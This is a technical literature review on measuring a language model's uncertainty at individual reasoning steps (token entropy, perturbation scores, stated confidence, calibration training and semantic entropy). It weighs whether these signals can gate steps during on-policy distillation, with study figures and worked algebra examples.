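Wen and colleagues don't report the chance level for their 10% and 20% cutoffs. Chance is close to 10% and 20% only for long responses, because they round the number of flagged sentences and always flag at least one. In a six-sentence response, both cutoffs flag one sentence, so chance is 17% for each. Small advantages over 10% therefore mean little without knowing the response lengths.

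For Llama on mathematics, ranking by maximum negative log-likelihood or entropy places 19% to 20% of first errors in the top tenth and 30% to 34% in the top fifth. This is better than chance, but adversarial perturbation places 45% and 59% there. For Mistral on mathematics, the mean scores perform at chance. CCP beats plain negative log-likelihood in most settings but only barely for Llama on mathematics, so harmless variation in wording explains only some of the missed errors.

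For the token scores, a sentence's maximum generally predicts errors better than its mean, perhaps partly because long sentences have both higher maxima and more errors. The test has no baseline that ranks sentences by length. The missing baseline matters less when comparing adversarial perturbation with maximum entropy, because both take the maximum over a sentence.

Even the best score gives many false alarms. Flagging the top tenth of a faulty 20-sentence response means flagging two sentences. At a success rate of 45%, fewer than one flag in four falls on the first error, and at 20%, one in ten does. To break even, the gate in the earlier example needed one in five blocked steps to be a supervisor error. Flags on later errors would also be useful. However, this test leaves out flawless solutions, where every flag would be a false alarm.

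The advantage shrinks on harder questions. Wen and colleagues tested 100 faulty responses from each of two newer models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-20b, adversarial perturbation found 32% of first errors in the top tenth, against 18% for maximum entropy and 23% for CCP. For a Qwen3.5 model, the figures were 36%, 28% and 30%. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points because it is based on only 100 responses.

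Perturbation is also poor at detecting factual mistakes. When the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models wrote biographies of celebrities, the two embedding scores detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for a score based on repeated sampling. If a supervisor recalls a formula incorrectly, the formula it produces may not depend much on the preceding text, so a small change to that text may not reveal the error.

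### Higher average entropy, weak separation

Other studies seem more favourable to plain entropy. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined competition mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They split each solution at paragraph breaks and had Gemini 3 Pro label the segments, with human checks. Mean token entropy rose sharply where a valid segment gave way to an invalid one. Invalid segments also had higher entropy overall (p < 0.001).

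Position may account for some of the overall difference. More than 85% of the transitions to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of a solution, so invalid segments would have higher entropy if the model were simply less certain early on. The local spike is harder to explain by position, because it stands out from the segments just before and after it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They gave four open models tasks with many similar steps, such as following a coin through 50 possible flips, and identified the positions where errors concentrated. In the coin task, most of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from writing the wrong person's name. They then compared entropy at these positions when the model was right and when it was wrong. Only one name is correct at the name position, so little of the entropy there comes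 from alternative wordings.

For Qwen2.5-7B, average entropy ranged from 0.07 to 0.24 across the seven tasks at wrong tokens and was at most 0.035 at right ones. The other models showed a similar pattern, except that when Qwen3-8B joined the last letters of a list of words, its average entropy rounded to 0.000 for both right and wrong tokens.

These differences are large in relative terms, but the entropy at errors is still low. For comparison, a distribution with a probability of 0.95 on one token and 0.05 on another has an entropy of 0.20. Either the models strongly preferred many of their wrong tokens, or a few very uncertain errors raised the average. A threshold of 0.20 would also flag the harmless "At", whose entropy is at least 1.6. Entropy can therefore separate right from wrong tokens at matched positions and still rank whole steps badly.

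Li and colleagues also used entropy to decide when to intervene. Whenever it rose above a fixed threshold, they switched off model components that a trained selector linked to errors. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 41.7% to 48.5%. When they supplied the true error positions instead, accuracy reached 61.3%, so the entropy threshold achieved about a third of the gain from perfect detection.

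A signal's mean can differ significantly between right and wrong steps even if the signal separates individual steps poorly. Suppose the entropies of 1,000 wrong steps and 9,000 right steps follow normal distributions with equal variance and means 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the steps are independent, the p-value is below 0.00000001. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Here it is 0.56, barely above chance. More data would lower the p-value further without changing the AUROC.

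A long tail can also keep the AUROC low, even when the means are far apart. Suppose right steps have an average entropy of 0.2. Suppose also that four in five wrong steps have the same distribution of entropy as right steps, and the remaining fifth have an entropy of 1.2, higher than any right step. The average for wrong steps is then 0.4, double that for right steps, but the AUROC is only 0.60. Zhu and colleagues' invalid segments do have a long tail of high entropy.

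In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured token entropy over whole responses, sampling 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 MATH problems. Mean entropy was 0.371 in wrong responses and 0.177 in right ones, but it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.746. The highest token entropy in a response had a lower AUROC, 0.677. Even right responses had an average peak of 3.1, equivalent to an even choice among about 23 tokens. A whole response contains so many harmless choices of wording that its maximum entropy predicts errors less well than its mean. Wen and colleagues mostly found the reverse for sentences.

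Ding and colleagues also found that wrong responses had lower entropy on questions the model usually got wrong. An entropy-based gate may therefore miss the supervisor's most consistent mistakes, which a learner would see most often.

### When falling entropy should mean progress

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when a model's growing certainty should track correctness at all. They study answer entropy, which measures how widely the final answers would spread if the model completed the solution many times from the current point. The assumption in the title is that when a step lowers answer entropy, it also makes the correct answer more likely on average:

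When a reasoning step lowers the entropy of the model's answer distribution, the log probability of the correct answer rises on average by at least ε, for some ε > 0.

They prove that a fall in entropy alone does not guarantee this, as a sign error shows. The equation −2(x − 5) = 6 has the solution x = 2, but wrongly expanding the left side to −2x − 10 gives x = −8. Suppose that, before the expansion, the supervisor would reach 2 on 60% of attempts and −8 on 40%. After it writes the wrong sign, the shares are 5% and 95%. Answer entropy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.20 nats, and the chance of a correct answer has fallen from 60% to 5%.

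Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that whether a model's confidence tracks correctness depends on its training. Pretraining on raw text rewards predictable continuations, whether or not they are correct. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions, or reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, ties the model's reasoning to correctness. They expect this link to weaken when problems are too hard for the model or unlike its training data.

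Testing the assumption directly would have required too much computation, so the researchers measured the correlation, within each solution, between answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means the model becomes more certain as the correct answer becomes more likely. They tested 16 open models, with 16 completions from each point in a solution.

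The results partly support the account. On GSM8K, the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.32 after pretraining alone and 0.76 in the instruction-tuned version. Training a pretrained Gemma model on worked GSM8K solutions also turned its correlation from negative to positive. But Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.78 with pretraining alone, so a positive correlation does not always require further training. On algebra problems from MATH, the correlation was negative for nine of the sixteen models.

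Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the MATH results to difficulty, but this may not explain the lowest one, −0.77 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Pathak and colleagues measured 63.6% accuracy on MATH problems for what appears to be the same model. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues limited each output to 600 tokens and grouped unreadable answers as a single "null" answer. Long solutions cut off at the limit would therefore all count as the same wrong answer, making the model appear certain.

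A distillation supervisor meets only some of these conditions. It has usually had the right kind of training, but a gate matters most on hard problems, where the link between confidence and correctness is weaker. The assumption also concerns reasoning that the model wrote itself, whereas in on-policy distillation the supervisor scores the learner's text. And because the assumption holds only on average, individual wrong steps can still make the supervisor more certain.

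The theory also does not directly justify using token entropy. Token entropy is high at the phrase "At the end of the match", although the alternative tokens all lead to the same answer. Measuring answer entropy would avoid this problem, but it requires generating many completions at every step.

### Access to the probabilities

All the results in this section come from models whose weights are public. Wen and colleagues' scores need the model's embeddings, and the adversarial version also needs gradients, so users of closed commercial models can't compute them.

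Calculating token entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, the user can calculate the margin exactly but can only put bounds on the entropy. For example, the top three tokens at "At" have a combined probability of 0.65. If the interface returned only those three from a vocabulary of 128,000, the entropy could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.5, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. At "left", where two tokens account for 99.5% of the probability, the range is only about 0.56 to 0.62. A short list is accurate enough where the model is confident, and a gate could treat every other position as uncertain.

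Commercial providers decide for each model whether to return token probabilities and can change this at any time, so anyone planning a gate should check the current documentation for the exact model. On-policy distillation also requires an interface that can score the learner's text, not just return probabilities for the supervisor's own output. If the supervisor returns only text, the gate has to rely on stated confidence or repeated sampling.

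## Asking the model how sure it is of each step

Even a language model that returns only text can give a number for how confident it is in a single reasoning step. Asking for this number requires neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling. What it can reveal depends on how and when the prompt asks for it.

### Four ways to ask

The most direct method is to prompt the model to write, after each step, the percent chance that the step is correct on its own. In the algebra example, a model that judged its steps well would write a low number after the sign error in step four and high numbers after the valid steps that follow. However, it has to write each number before later steps can expose a mistake. The number also becomes part of the text the model continues from, so asking for it can change the solution.

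A running estimate is the model's estimate of the chance that every step so far is right. If step four is wrong, the estimate should drop there and stay low, since the chain can't become right again. A gate that blocked every step with a low running estimate would also block steps five to ten, so the gate has to be triggered by the drop. Even without a mistake, the estimate should fall gradually. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Unlike the step percentage, the running estimate can reflect later evidence, such as a failed check at step ten, but it would then drop at step ten instead of at the mistake.

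Asking the model for its confidence after the whole chain lets it use all of this evidence, but a single number can't show which step is wrong. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try several versions in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. One asks for five guesses with a confidence for each, and another asks the model to look for flaws in the finished reasoning in a new session.

The fourth method is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues used in their 2022 study. The model reads a proposed answer and judges whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "true". To score a step, one would show the model the problem and the solution so far and ask about the last line. This leaves the solution unchanged. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it produces fewer ties than written percentages, which tend to be a few round numbers. However, P(True) requires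 token probabilities, and a model that would write the same wrong formula again will probably also judge it true.

### Stated confidence at the first error

Theron asked for both the step percentage and the running estimate after every step. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each attempted 550 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) each attempted 400, with eight attempts per problem. Of these 15,200 attempts, 3,873 followed the format and were on problems that the model solved only some of the time. The judge found a first error in 2,017 of those 3,873.

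| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Step percentage at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Running estimate at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average running estimate in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Running estimate drops ten points or more at the first error | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
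| The same drop at matched correct steps | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of the step percentage within step position | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| AUROC of the running estimate within step position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

All four models remained almost fully confident at their first error. Llama's running estimate dropped 1.2 points more at a first error than at the same step number in error-free attempts at the same problem (95% interval 0.6 to 1.9). The difference was under half a point for Qwen and Mistral, with intervals that included zero, and exactly zero for Phi-4.

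If 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a gate that blocked every step at which Llama's running estimate dropped by ten points or more would block about 9 of the wrong steps and 37 correct ones. About 19% of the blocked steps would be errors, just under the 20% at which the gate in the earlier example broke even. The other 91 errors would still reach the learner. With Qwen, 11% of the blocked steps would be errors, barely better than the 10% expected from blocking at random. Mistral's running estimate dropped this far at only five first errors, too few to judge.

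The AUROCs count every step from the first error onwards as wrong, which is unfair to the step percentage, as explained earlier. Theron doesn't report an AUROC for first errors alone. Comparing drops at the first error avoids this problem, and it also shows that the percentage responds very little to the error.

The running estimate added almost nothing to the step percentage. At the first error, the two differed by less than half a percentage point on average in every model. Multiplying Qwen's step percentages up to that point would give a running estimate of about 86%, but Qwen wrote 95%. It seems to have repeated the step percentage instead of combining the risks of all the steps so far.

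Theron also tested whether confidence recovers faster after a drop at an error than after a drop in an error-free solution. Faster recovery would hide the error from a gate that checks one step later. There was no sign of this, but the test included only 117 drops, 88 of them from Llama.

### Writing doubt into the solution

In the second half of the study, Theron changed the percentages to see whether they affect what the models write next. Theron cut off each faulty solution just after the text of its first wrong step, set both percentages to 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue eight times. Some prompts also contained a rule to recheck earlier steps whenever the running estimate was below 50%. For comparison, Theron inserted the 95% and 10% tags after correct steps at similar depths. Including the other conditions, the models wrote 27,568 continuations.

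The first two columns of figures below give the share of continuations that ended in the right answer, first with the 95% tag and then with the 10% tag.

| Model and prompt | After a wrong step | After a correct step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recheck rule | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
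| Llama-3.1-8B, recheck rule | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B, recheck rule | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, recheck rule | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

Without the recheck rule, the 10% tag after a wrong step raised the share of right answers by 3.7 to 22.5 points. So the models can make some use of a warning they don't produce themselves. But the same tag after a correct step lowered the share of right answers in every case, by as much as 22.8 points for Llama with the recheck rule.

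The tag led the models to recheck correct steps about as often as wrong ones. With the recheck rule, Llama's continuations contained words such as "wait" or "mistake" after 92.3% of wrong steps and 91.7% of correct ones. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases.

These results matter for a gate that has the supervisor redo a doubtful step instead of handing it to the learner. The break-even precision in the last column is the share of flagged steps that must really be wrong for redoing them to pay off:

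break-even precision = loss after correct steps / (gain after wrong steps + loss after correct steps).

For Llama without the recheck rule, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. If a tenth of steps were wrong, only about 19% of the steps flagged by drops in Llama's own confidence would be errors, so a separate checker would have to flag the errors.

The required precision is probably higher, because Theron measures the gain against a 95% tag, while a supervisor without a checker would keep the percentage it wrote itself. Against that baseline, the gain falls from 10.2 to 7.4 points for Llama and from 3.7 to 1.8 points for Mistral. If the models' own percentages preserve right answers as well as the 95% tag does, the break-even precision becomes about 64% for Llama and 81% for Mistral.

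The formula also assumes a single flag, but a checker that reads every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Theron calculates that a checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would disrupt 23% of solutions before they reach step six. The 20.5% for Phi-4 is also uncertain because the loss after correct steps in that row was not statistically significant.

### How far the finding extends

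The study is a preprint by a single author, Theron, who also did the only human check of the judge's labels on the experiment's own solutions. That check covered Qwen and Llama but not Mistral or Phi-4. The code and data are public, but no other group has confirmed the analysis yet.

However, the main result doesn't depend much on the labels. If a model writes nearly the same number after every step, that number will predict errors poorly however the steps are labelled. Confidence was also just as flat one step before and one step after the labelled error, so small mistakes in locating errors can't explain the result. The figures for Phi-4 are the least certain because they come from only 25 problems.

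The study is good evidence against gating on the confidence percentages that models of this size write while solving school and competition mathematics. It tested only one prompt format and no models trained for long reasoning. Phi-4 did no better than the others despite having about twice as many parameters, but this is weak evidence about much larger supervisors.

The models also rated steps they had written themselves, as in ordinary distillation. In on-policy distillation, the supervisor would instead rate the learner's steps, probably in a separate prompt.

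Theron suggests three possible reasons for the flat confidence. The model may tend to continue as if the step it has just written were right. It may be too weak to check the step. Or its token probabilities may reflect the error while the written percentage does not. Theron proposes two experiments but did not run them. Having the model rate the same steps in a fresh prompt would help separate the first two explanations, and comparing the percentages with token entropy would test the third.

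### Reasoning models and longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested four models trained to reason at length before answering: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. The questions came from five sets covering science, general knowledge and professional subjects.

The models often stated a confidence above 85% even when their answer was wrong. The study grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). ECE was low on easy sets, where high confidence is usually justified, and much higher on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model scored below 40%.

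Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning length of Claude and o3-mini. Longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the five sets. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and ECE rose. Mei and colleagues write in their abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but this was true mainly where the extra reasoning didn't lead to more right answers.

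The errors that longer reasoning did not fix are the most relevant to a gate. On questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning length, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between the shortest and longest settings. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the increase means that the models became more confident while their answers remained wrong.

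When a fresh session had to find flaws in the reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) fell for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but rose for Claude. In the paper's worked example, a model's confidence in a wrong date fell from 75% to 20%. A neutral prompt to review the reasoning, which didn't mention flaws, slightly worsened average calibration.

An overconfident model can reduce its ECE by lowering every score equally, so a lower ECE after the second look doesn't necessarily mean that the model found its errors. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from uniformly lower scores.

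In one study, one of the prompts asked the model for its confidence at each step, but the researchers scored only the final answers. They call for new tests of calibration at intermediate steps.

### Rating its own answer or a user's

In a chat model's input, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer in either a previous reply from the model or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

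On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, average confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The gap was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for a written percentage and 26.8 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points, in the same order. The pattern also held on GSM8K, where the average gaps for the open models were 19.5, 10.1 and 13.5 points.

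Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented all four options for each MMLU question one at a time, including ones the model would not have chosen. The difference therefore comes from whether the answer appears as the model's or the user's, rather than from the model having chosen it. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers. It was between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

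Training affected calibration more than the chat format did. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the ECE of P(True) was 2 points after pretraining alone and 65 points in the instruction-tuned chat version. P(True) was still better calibrated than the written percentage in all six chat models.

A gate could easily use this finding by asking about each step in a new conversation, with the step in the user's message. This format suits on-policy distillation because the learner wrote the text. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues rated whole answers and reported calibration, so their results don't show that the change helps rank wrong steps below right ones. Part of the improvement may again come from lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

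### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train a model to state more accurate confidence. RLCR, an existing method, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 20% earns −0.04.

This reward can only teach the model about percentages that it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one response in twenty, so training had little chance to reinforce low percentages.

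Their method, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. CalibSFT samples 50 responses to each question and sets the confidence target for each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for an incorrect one. The model learns to copy reasoning only from correct responses, but it learns confidence targets from all responses.

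The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems like those used in training and eight sets of other questions. ECE is in percentage points.

| Training | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Other questions AUROC | Other questions ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 34.4 | 0.66 | 46.9 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 | 14.2 | 0.61 | 25.5 |
| RLCR alone | 0.82 | 14.5 | 0.69 | 31.2 |
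| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 8.6 | 0.71 | 18.2 |

The combination performed best in all four columns. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE on unfamiliar questions, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Someone who looked only at ECE would have chosen a signal that ranks answers worse than the untrained one.

Even the AUROC of 0.86 is weak evidence that the model can identify wrong steps. Half of each CalibSFT target comes from the question's success rate, so the model can improve its score by learning which questions are hard, without getting better at finding the wrong step in a solution.

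Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the weakness lies in writing confidence as a number. Models trained this way still used only a handful of values, which right and wrong answers often shared. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and computes

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. The score resembles P(True), but training adjusts it directly towards a target based on whether the answer is correct and how often other attempts at the question succeed. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, in both mathematics and code. CREDO produces one score per answer, and reading that score requires token probabilities, so it would not help with a supervisor that returns only text.

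Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models on factual questions in two ways. In the first, the model states a confidence p after its answer and receives a reward of 2p − p² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. This training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 38.3 to 4.9 points, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

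The second way comes closer to a step-level signal. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A small classifier then read the model's internal activations near the first marker and decided whether to look up more information. On a development set, this system flagged 88.2% of wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training, and 83.2% of the answers it flagged were wrong. However, the trained model got about 71% of questions wrong on average across six question sets. If the development set was similarly hard, about 71% of randomly flagged answers would also have been wrong.

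Guo and colleagues, like Wang's and Fan's teams, scored uncertainty against the final answer rather than labelled steps. Their training reward also depends on the final answer. A right answer earns 5 without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earns −2 without a marker and 0 with one. If writing the marker doesn't change the answer, using it gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 57%. There is a penalty for using the marker more than twice, but the reward doesn't depend on where the marker appears, so a marker beside a correct ninth step earns as much as one beside the sign error in step four.

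## Sampling again: self-consistency and semantic entropy

If a model returns only text, a user can still run it several times on the same problem and check whether the results agree. The two main measures of agreement are self-consistency and semantic entropy. Researchers designed both for whole answers, so anyone scoring a single step has to decide what to sample and what to compare.

### Methods built for whole answers

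*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method for improving accuracy by having a model solve the same problem many times and choosing the most common final answer. With 40 samples per problem, Google's PaLM-540B got 74.4% of GSM8K problems right, up from 56.5% with one. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones, even when their reasoning differs. If so, the share of samples that agree can also serve as a confidence signal.

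Counting votes works only if answers can match exactly, as numbers do. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) handles free text by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the answer.

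Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A small language model trained to recognise entailment tests for this. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the model was right on 92.7% of answers to trivia questions and 95.5% of answers to questions about a given text.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities:

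semantic entropy = −Σ (n/M) × log(n/M), summed over the groups,

where M is the number of samples and n is the number in each group. They used ten samples per question and tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics problems. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy based on token probabilities predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691 and P(True) 0.698. The text-only version performed about as well as the full one. All these scores are for answers of about one sentence, not for labelled reasoning steps.

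### Sampling one step or the rest of the solution

The way to score a step that takes less compute is to stop the supervisor just before that step, have it write only that step several times, and group the results by meaning. With ten samples per step, this takes about ten times as many tokens as writing the solution once. Grouping ten samples takes up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions, but only nine if all the samples mean the same thing.

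The alternative is to measure answer entropy by letting every sample run to the end and comparing the final answers. Comparing numbers takes almost no compute, but the sampling takes a lot. In a ten-step solution, each sample runs for ten steps if it starts at step one and for only one if it starts at step ten, or 5.5 on average. Ten samples at every step therefore take 55 times as many tokens as the original solution. In general, k samples at each of n equally long steps take k(n + 1)/2 times as many tokens, which is 505 times as many for ten samples and a hundred steps.

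*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) examines a way to reduce this computation by estimating answer entropy from a few short completions at each step boundary. The paper is a preregistered reproduction of an earlier claim that entropy falling at every step predicts a correct solution, but the size of the total fall does not. It reports that the token limit and the rule for splitting steps affect the measurement. Even if the claim holds, it concerns whole solutions and does not identify which step is wrong.

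Whichever method is used, the samples should start before the step being scored. Samples that start after a sign error show how consistently later steps build on the error. In the earlier example, writing the wrong sign cut answer entropy from 0.67 to 0.20.

### Ten samples of one step

Suppose the supervisor has to solve −2(x − 5) = 6 and writes its next step ten times. The table shows three possible results.

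| The ten samples | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven correctly expand the left side to −2x + 10, two write −2x − 10 and one writes −2x + 5 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Five expand the bracket and five divide both sides by −2, all correctly | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| All ten write −2x − 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the total. A gate that blocked every step with an entropy above 0.5 would block the steps in the first two rows and pass the one in the third. The second row is a false alarm, because both methods are valid. The third is a missed error, because the supervisor makes the same mistake every time and asking it again produces no disagreement.

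The false alarm depends on how the samples are grouped. Both correct equations have the solution x = 2, so they are logically equivalent, but an entailment model that compares the meanings of two lines would probably put them in different groups. The model's accuracy on trivia answers is also weak evidence of how well it would recognise that −2x + 10 and 2(5 − x) are equal.

Running the samples to the end removes this false alarm, since both methods give x = 2. It still doesn't catch the missed error, because all ten samples end in x = −8. It can also create new false alarms. If the samples diverge only at step nine, their final answers disagree from step one onwards, so every step before the ninth gets a low score.

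Semantic entropy also measures uncertainty about what to write next, so it doesn't depend on which line was actually written. In the first row, it is 0.80 whether the supervisor's solution contains −2x + 10 or −2x + 5. Self-consistency does depend on the line if we define it as the share of samples that match that line, which would be 0.7 for −2x + 10 and 0.1 for −2x + 5. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the line, so a low share may mean only that the supervisor would confidently write something else.

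Entropy doesn't depend on which group of samples is right. Nine correct samples and one wrong one give 0.33, and so do nine identical wrong samples and one correct one. If the supervisor makes the same mistake on 90% of attempts, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples will contain it, in which case the entropy will be zero. More samples would help here, but not if the supervisor always makes the mistake.

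Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, and they explicitly exclude systematic reasoning errors and false beliefs learned in training. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formally divides total uncertainty into the spread of outputs under one model and the uncertainty about which model is right. Semantic entropy is exactly the first part and leaves out the second. Ten samples from one supervisor come from the same weights, so they can't show that another, equally plausible model would have written a different sign.

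Farquhar and colleagues ran into the false-alarm problem when they tested biographies written by GPT-4. If the model regenerated a sentence from the preceding text, it might give a fact about the person's family one time and about their profession the next. So they turned each claim into questions it would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and compared those with the claim. For the algebra step, the question might be "What is −2(x − 5) when expanded?", which removes the choice of method. Writing the questions takes extra model calls, and they tested the method on 150 claims about 21 people, not on reasoning steps.

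### More correct solutions in larger models

A stronger supervisor may be able to continue in more valid ways, which would make the false alarms more common. Kadavath and colleagues found an early example in 2022, when they drew 200 samples per question from models with up to 52 billion parameters and measured the entropy of the exact text, without grouping by meaning. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the AUROC fell as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, so high entropy no longer meant that the model couldn't solve the problem.

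Grouping by meaning should reduce this effect. Farquhar and colleagues found that AUROC varied little with model size, ranging from 0.78 to 0.81. But their questions asked for one short answer, and it is much easier to tell that two sentences name the same city than that two programs do the same thing. Reasoning steps fall between these two cases in difficulty. Programs can also be grouped by running them on test inputs, but most steps in a proof can't be tested this way.

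### When the same error recurs

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors repeated sampling misses and the disagreements between samples come from two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and may repeat it in every sample, which makes the agreement misleading. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and its samples disagree.

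To tell committed failures from persistent ones, they recorded token entropy, margin and three related signals over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of each solution, and over the whole solution. A simple classifier then used the averages and maxima of these signals to predict whether the final answer was wrong. If the classifier predicted best from an early part of the solution, they called the failures committed and the end of that part the "commitment point". If it predicted best from the whole solution, they called the failures persistent.

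The study covers 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a question set in mathematics, science or programming. The models range from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the configurations use the same model and question set at different difficulty levels, so there are 20 distinct pairings. Thoria and colleagues classified 14 configurations as committed and nine as persistent, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23.

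This support is weaker than it sounds, because a configuration counted as committed only if an early part of the solution beat the whole. All 14 were therefore bound to satisfy the prediction. The gain was also small. Pooled over the committed configurations, the best early part improved PR-AUC by 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). Choosing the best of up to six lengths on the same data used to measure the gain tends to exaggerate it. In at least nine of the 14 configurations, the interval for the difference included zero.

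The labels are for whole answers. The commitment point is the length at which token signals best predict a wrong final answer, and nobody checked whether the first error was near that point. A gate could not use the commitment point to decide which step to block.

Thoria and colleagues also compared token signals with self-consistency. Three models each answered the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 15 times. The share of samples that agreed predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for token signals from one solution. Adding the token signals to agreement raised the score slightly for every model, but the interval for each gain included zero.

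| Model | Type of failure on GPQA | Gain from adding token signals to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Committed (weak evidence) | +0.026 |
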